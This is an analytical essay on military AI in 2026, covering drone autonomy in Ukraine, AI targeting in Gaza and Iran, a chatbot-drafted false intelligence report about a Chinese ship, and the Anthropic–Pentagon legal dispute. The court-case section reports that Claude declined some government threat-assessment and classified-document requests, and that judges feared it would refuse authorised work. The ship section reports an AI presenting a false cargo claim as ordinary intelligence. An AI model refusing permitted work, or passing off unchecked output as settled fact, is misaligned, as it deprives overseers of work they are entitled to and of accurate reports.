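In March 2026 Transformer found that no weapon in the war was fully autonomous. A person still took part at some stage of each attack, often because the hardware required it but sometimes only because of a choice in the software. However, the makers of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* in October 2023 that it had already carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. If human approval is only a software setting, a unit could switch it off without outsiders knowing, so it is uncertain how far full autonomy had gone by late 2026.

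Autonomy can remove the final chance to call off an attack, which matters most in towns. But some of the best-documented drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine did not depend on it. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone pilots, who could see their victims on video, had deliberately attacked civilians in the Kherson region, killing almost 150 people.

Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, object to the way armies and technology companies treat Ukraine as a laboratory. Marijn Hoijtink, a co-author, argues that people who see war as a series of experiments can treat every failure as a lesson for the next experiment, so no failure counts against experimenting itself. She also warns that experimentation puts risky technology into use before anyone knows its long-term effects. Both warnings are fair for an army that can wait, but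 Ukraine mostly can't, because its soldiers have to fight without the equipment while it is being tested.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to identify people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said that AI had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, while intelligence officers had previously found about 50 a year. He said the army attacked about half of the new targets.

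Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published in April 2024. The six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers it relied on said that Lavender rated how likely each man in Gaza was to belong to an armed group and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. After a sample check suggested that about 90 per cent of the identifications were correct, officers could adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Two said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

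The army denied much of this, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was only a database for comparing intelligence from different sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. In both accounts a person made the decision, but the accounts differ on how much that person checked. Records of how long each review lasted could settle this, but the army has not published them.

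If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Reviewing every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours of work. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 6,170 hours, or about 206 hours for each of 30 officers. An army of Israel's size could have spared those officers, so if the reported 20 seconds is right, a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for it. Even ten minutes might be too short to establish who someone is.

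Monocle reports that critics worry faster targeting can lower the threshold for using lethal force. In Gaza it is hard to separate this effect from commanders' orders. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, but its total includes fighters and does not show which attacks software suggested. If the officers' account is accurate, much of the harm came from how many civilian deaths commanders would accept, and even a perfect list of militants would not have protected the families who lived with them. Some of the rest, by their account, came from officers who approved names they had barely checked. None of the six officers described a system that attacked anyone on its own.

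### One school among a thousand targets

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Planners prepared the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps propose and rank targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the system, which reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and American forces hit more than 3,000 within days.

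The first day's strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) put the death toll at nearly 200, including about 120 children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* later put it at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

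The site had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images taken years before the attack showed walls around the school, separate entrances and a playground. An American analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. Other people reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry. The database, which dates from the 1980s, supplies both target lists and no-strike lists, so a single outdated entry could make the school a target and keep it off the no-strike list.

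The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target before the attack and remained confident throughout that the site was military. Several reviews help much less when everyone relies on the same record. If five reviewers each miss one error in five and work from separate evidence, only about 0.03 per cent of errors get past all of them (0.2⁵). If all five trust the same outdated entry, the figure could be close to 20 per cent.

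The reviewers also had little time. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, so staff had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. When American officials set out to update several thousand old targets in North Korea in 2017, the most important ones alone took more than a year. AI can speed up compiling a target list, but it could not update the imagery of Minab, which was reportedly seven years old.

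Before the war, Central Command, which ran the campaign, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the school. American doctrine gives commanders an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this on the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Decoder writes that it remains unclear whether Central Command used it.

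AI's role in the error is only partly known. Pentagon investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the attack, the company built tools to look for such faults.

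No published evidence shows that AI chose the Iranian school as a target, or that planners would have spared it without AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the attack showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. "Semi-autonomous" seems the wrong word for an attack that people reviewed and approved at several stages. More likely, they trusted an incorrect record and assumed that the software would catch any errors in it.

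Supporters of faster adoption can fairly say that the oldest technology involved did the most damage. The replacement for the targeting database is years behind schedule. An automatic comparison with Google Maps might have led someone to recheck the target, and a program could check 1,000 targets this way overnight without delaying an attack. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the military's AI centre, puts more of the blame on people. He says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting has declined as a profession over two decades. Better software would help, but someone would still have to investigate the problems it flags.

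The public knows the investigators' findings only through unnamed officials, who may prefer to blame software or another office. Hindustan Times reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike. In June, Donald Trump said he did not think the United States was to blame. By October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigators' report at least until after the midterm elections. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack in both the school strike and a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people.

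### The Chinese ship

An error in the same war nearly caused a confrontation with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the incident. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

In the spring, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost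 started a war’ between US and China* described the government's tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The analyst then used AI a second time, to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This second use may have mattered more than the first. Officers might have doubted a chatbot's answer, but the report looked like any other, and those who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence.

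American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

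CNN did not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the published accounts do not explain why officials looked at the intelligence again. The reason matters for judging how narrowly they avoided a mistake. If someone always examines the intelligence before a boarding, the safeguards worked, though very late, but the next false report might go undetected if this one was caught only because an officer happened to become suspicious.

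One source said that the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes this remark to the same person who called the report "entirely false", while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two remarks to different people. In both accounts, the claim about war is one person's judgement of what might have happened. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, though it would not necessarily have led to war between the United States and China.

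The chatbot may have saved the analyst hours of work, which can matter when a suspect ship is heading for port. At 14 knots, a ship covers 336 nautical miles in a day, but only 14 in the hour a second analyst might have needed to compare the report with the manifest. The military sent out aircraft and prepared a boarding party before anyone effectively checked the report this way.

The chatbot could not order a boarding, so the danger came from people trusting its output. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. The study did not test whether intelligence analysts behave the same way, but several of CNN's sources thought young analysts in particular were likely to trust these tools too readily, according to Știrile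 ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Some older officials, including supporters of military AI, said it had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

The agencies use different tools under different rules and have no common standard for checking AI output. They could require analysts to label any report written with the help of AI, and require a second person to check the original documents before forces act on the report. Neither rule would slow the development of AI, so all but the strictest opponents of regulation could accept both. The rules would delay some reports, however, and the Pentagon's strategy of rapid adoption discourages such delays.

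### Faster armies and slower checks

An accelerationist can take these wars as evidence that the side that adapts faster survives. The argument fits Ukraine best, because Ukraine faces a larger army and needs drones that jamming can't stop. It fits the American attack on Iran less well, because the United States chose the date and could have taken longer to review its targets. Defenders of the attack could reply that destroying many missiles on the first day saves the people they would have killed, and that a delay would have given Iran time to hide the missiles. That may be true, but it only justifies striking missile launchers first, not striking every target on a long list at once.

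Ukraine's experience is also weaker evidence about frontier AI than accelerationists might hope. Ukraine has gained from deploying modest AI quickly and changing it often, which an army could do even if the companies building the most capable models slowed down.

Advocates of restraint can reply that software can produce wrong targets faster than analysts can catch them. Suppose that 1 per cent of the entries in a database of 1,000 targets are wrong, and that ten analysts can each verify five targets a day. If the attack begins in four days, they can verify 200, and about eight of the other 800 will be wrong. Software that produces the list in an hour instead of a week reduces that number only if the army uses the time saved to check more targets. The available accounts of Gaza and Iran suggest that armies used the time to attack more targets.

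This argument is strongest against AI that proposes targets. It is weaker against a drone that follows a truck its pilot has just seen, because the pilot has already made the most important check. But it would apply to a drone that searched for its own targets, since nobody would look at them before the attack.

Nobody can test either reading properly, because no army has fought the same war both with and without AI. Errors like those in Iran also predate the technology. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency and their databases still showed the embassy at its old address. To show whether AI makes such errors more or less common, an army would have to publish how many targets it struck and how many were mistakes, before and after it adopted AI. Congress took a smaller step towards such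 disclosure in October, when draft defence bills in both houses included provisions requiring the Pentagon to hand over its report on Minab.

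## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The war in Iran began one day after his order, and Claude reportedly helped planners choose targets there. The dispute went to court, so the government had to hand over emails and memos that would normally have stayed private.

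### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

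That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

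Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to the armed forces, if the company did not accept all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the armed forces and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide it without the limits.

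Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. Trump announced his order at 3:47 pm on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026) reports. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for payroll.

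### Two laws and two rulings

The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

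Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the law Lin considered in California deals mainly with adversaries who might sabotage a system. The law that went to the federal appeals court in Washington covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how the technology works.

Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against it on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, which it did not. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised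 it in the press. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She also noted that right after the announcements of 27 February, the Pentagon was still seeking a contract and wrote "we are very close here", which officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to do.

The Washington court declined to suspend the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does,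 not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her distinction is sensible, because a buyer can plan around a limit it has read in a contract but not around hidden sabotage. The majority was partly worried about refusals built into the model, which are harder to plan for. PJ Media reports that Claude had declined some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. But Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work, so those refusals are weak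 evidence about the version the Pentagon was using by 2026.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider on 13 October. It argued that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample.

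As of 20 November the Pentagon could still bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other agencies remained free to use it. That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This doesn't match Lin's account, in which only two prohibitions were still in dispute. Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms, or he may interpret the two prohibitions very broadly.

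### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against automating high-stakes decisions, but the two companies' terms differ more than their red lines suggest.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
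| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Enforcement | By contract only; the company cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |

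OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main candidate is Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack. The clause therefore might not stop the model from directing drone attacks for which a commander had chosen only a road and a time.

OpenAI argues that its model could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because it runs only in data centres and such a weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud does prevent a frontier model from working inside a weapon that has lost its connection, but it doesn't keep the model out of the decisions that lead to an attack. For example, a model in a data centre could study a day of surveillance video, choose forty trucks as targets and send each one's position to a drone. A small vision program on each drone could then find its truck and dive, even if the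 enemy had jammed the radio. Transformer cites reports in The Atlantic and The Verge that make the same objection.

OpenAI's filters, which it calls classifiers, are meant to catch forbidden uses. A filter might recognise a request for a list of targets, but it couldn't detect whether an officer had checked the list before the drones took off. The Verge's source also said that OpenAI could not use its filters to block anything the government considered legal. Sam Altman reportedly told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

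OpenAI says later changes in law or Pentagon policy would not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but a future defence secretary could dispute it.

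OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the protection against surveillance on 2 March by adding wording that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Words like "deliberate" still leave out unintended surveillance, and Anthropic had warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

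OpenAI therefore seems to have accepted weaker prohibitions but kept more technical control, since it can update its filters while the Pentagon is using the model. This makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic mainly because it feared a supplier's control over the software.

### Other companies, employees and users

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its model Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement stated that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, but Google got no veto over lawful operations. This wording reads more like a statement of intent than a limit,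 because the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate.

Many employees of these companies took Anthropic's side. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter, and some filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart the weekend after the ban. The brief and the resignation are better evidence of conviction than the downloads, since anyone can install a free app out of curiosity.

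### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If Congress and the courts allow a military operation, a supplier should not be able to forbid it. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't choose which targets its bombers attack, and few people would want it to.

A limit can also cause trouble in battle even when the supplier means well. PJ Media reports that Pentagon officials argued commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. For example, a warship's crew might use a model to tell incoming missiles from decoys and assign interceptors. Nobody would have time to approve each shot, and one of the attackers might be a piloted aircraft. The crew would need to know before the attack whether this counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", and a lawyer's opinion that the limit probably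 doesn't apply may not be enough.

Michael adds that the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons makers, so a model they cannot use for weapons is a poor fit. This is a good argument for the narrow designation, because cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other companies sell to the Pentagon. The argument does not support Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

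Lin suggested a simpler solution in March. If the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. That would have been difficult because Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. The Pentagon was right to worry about depending on one supplier, but it could have reduced the risk by hiring a second.

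Hegseth's policy of seeking new models within 30 days of release makes this dependence worse. Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery, but a supplier can change what its model refuses to do with each new version, so the Pentagon will face that risk more often than if it kept a well-tested model for two years.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that today's frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. One reason, according to a comparison in Transformer, is that nobody has prepared Claude or ChatGPT for a battlefield the way Waymo prepared its self-driving taxis for the road. Waymo collected data from millions of miles of driving and tested its cars under human supervision, and it still operates only in carefully mapped places.

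The Pentagon could reply that its rules require testing, so its officials would find out whether a model was ready. But Hegseth's strategy also lets officials waive internal requirements, which makes the testing rules less reassuring. Anthropic also knows how its models tend to fail, which a military tester might take months to discover. This is mainly a reason to listen to the company's warnings, and doesn't mean the company should have the final say.

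Anthropic's argument about surveillance is stronger, because better models would make the problem worse. American agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone location records, without a warrant, but a lack of staff has limited what they can do with it. If an analyst needed ten minutes to review each person's movements, reviewing 100 million people would take nearly 17 million hours, or a year's work for more than 8,000 analysts. AI could allow a handful of staff to do it without any change in the law.

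OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, accepting Anthropic's limit would have changed little in practice, though the Pentagon could still object to having to ask a company's permission. Both sides would be better off with a statute, since a company's rule stops applying once the government switches to a competitor. Senator Slotkin's bill would put limits on autonomous weapons into law.

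Most independent commentators have criticised the punishment more than they have defended Anthropic's limits. The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead of invoking a rarely used law. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

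*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI as an argument against the company. If courts accept that argument, other companies will have a reason to keep quiet about the dangers of their models.

### Refusal as an obstacle to speed

Neither side wanted the armed forces to adopt AI slowly. Amodei said that Anthropic already supported about 98 to 99 per cent of potential military uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. That figure is his own estimate, and the remaining uses could be disproportionately important. Anthropic had also put its models on classified networks before any other frontier developer, and it offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable. A better model could remove its objection to these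 weapons, but not its objection to mass surveillance, which is about rights.

The case is therefore evidence that people can want AI to advance quickly and still want limits on its military use. It also shows that Hegseth's version of acceleration made little allowance for a supplier's doubts. He said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and after months of negotiation he gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms.

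His order probably did not make the armed forces faster, at least at first. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, the two limits had not affected any government mission. The Pentagon gave up a system its staff already knew, though it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months and used it in the Iran war. Over several years, the order may still speed up adoption if it persuades other suppliers not to ask for limits.

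One dispute can't show how the government would treat a company it liked better. OpenAI asked for similar red lines and got a contract, which may be due to its weaker wording, its better relations with the administration, or both. The dispute also can't show what most companies would do under the same pressure. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small drone-software company whose only customer was the Pentagon would probably have signed. The courts never had to decide whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and neither side has published a test of Claude in such a weapon, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's main reason for refusing.
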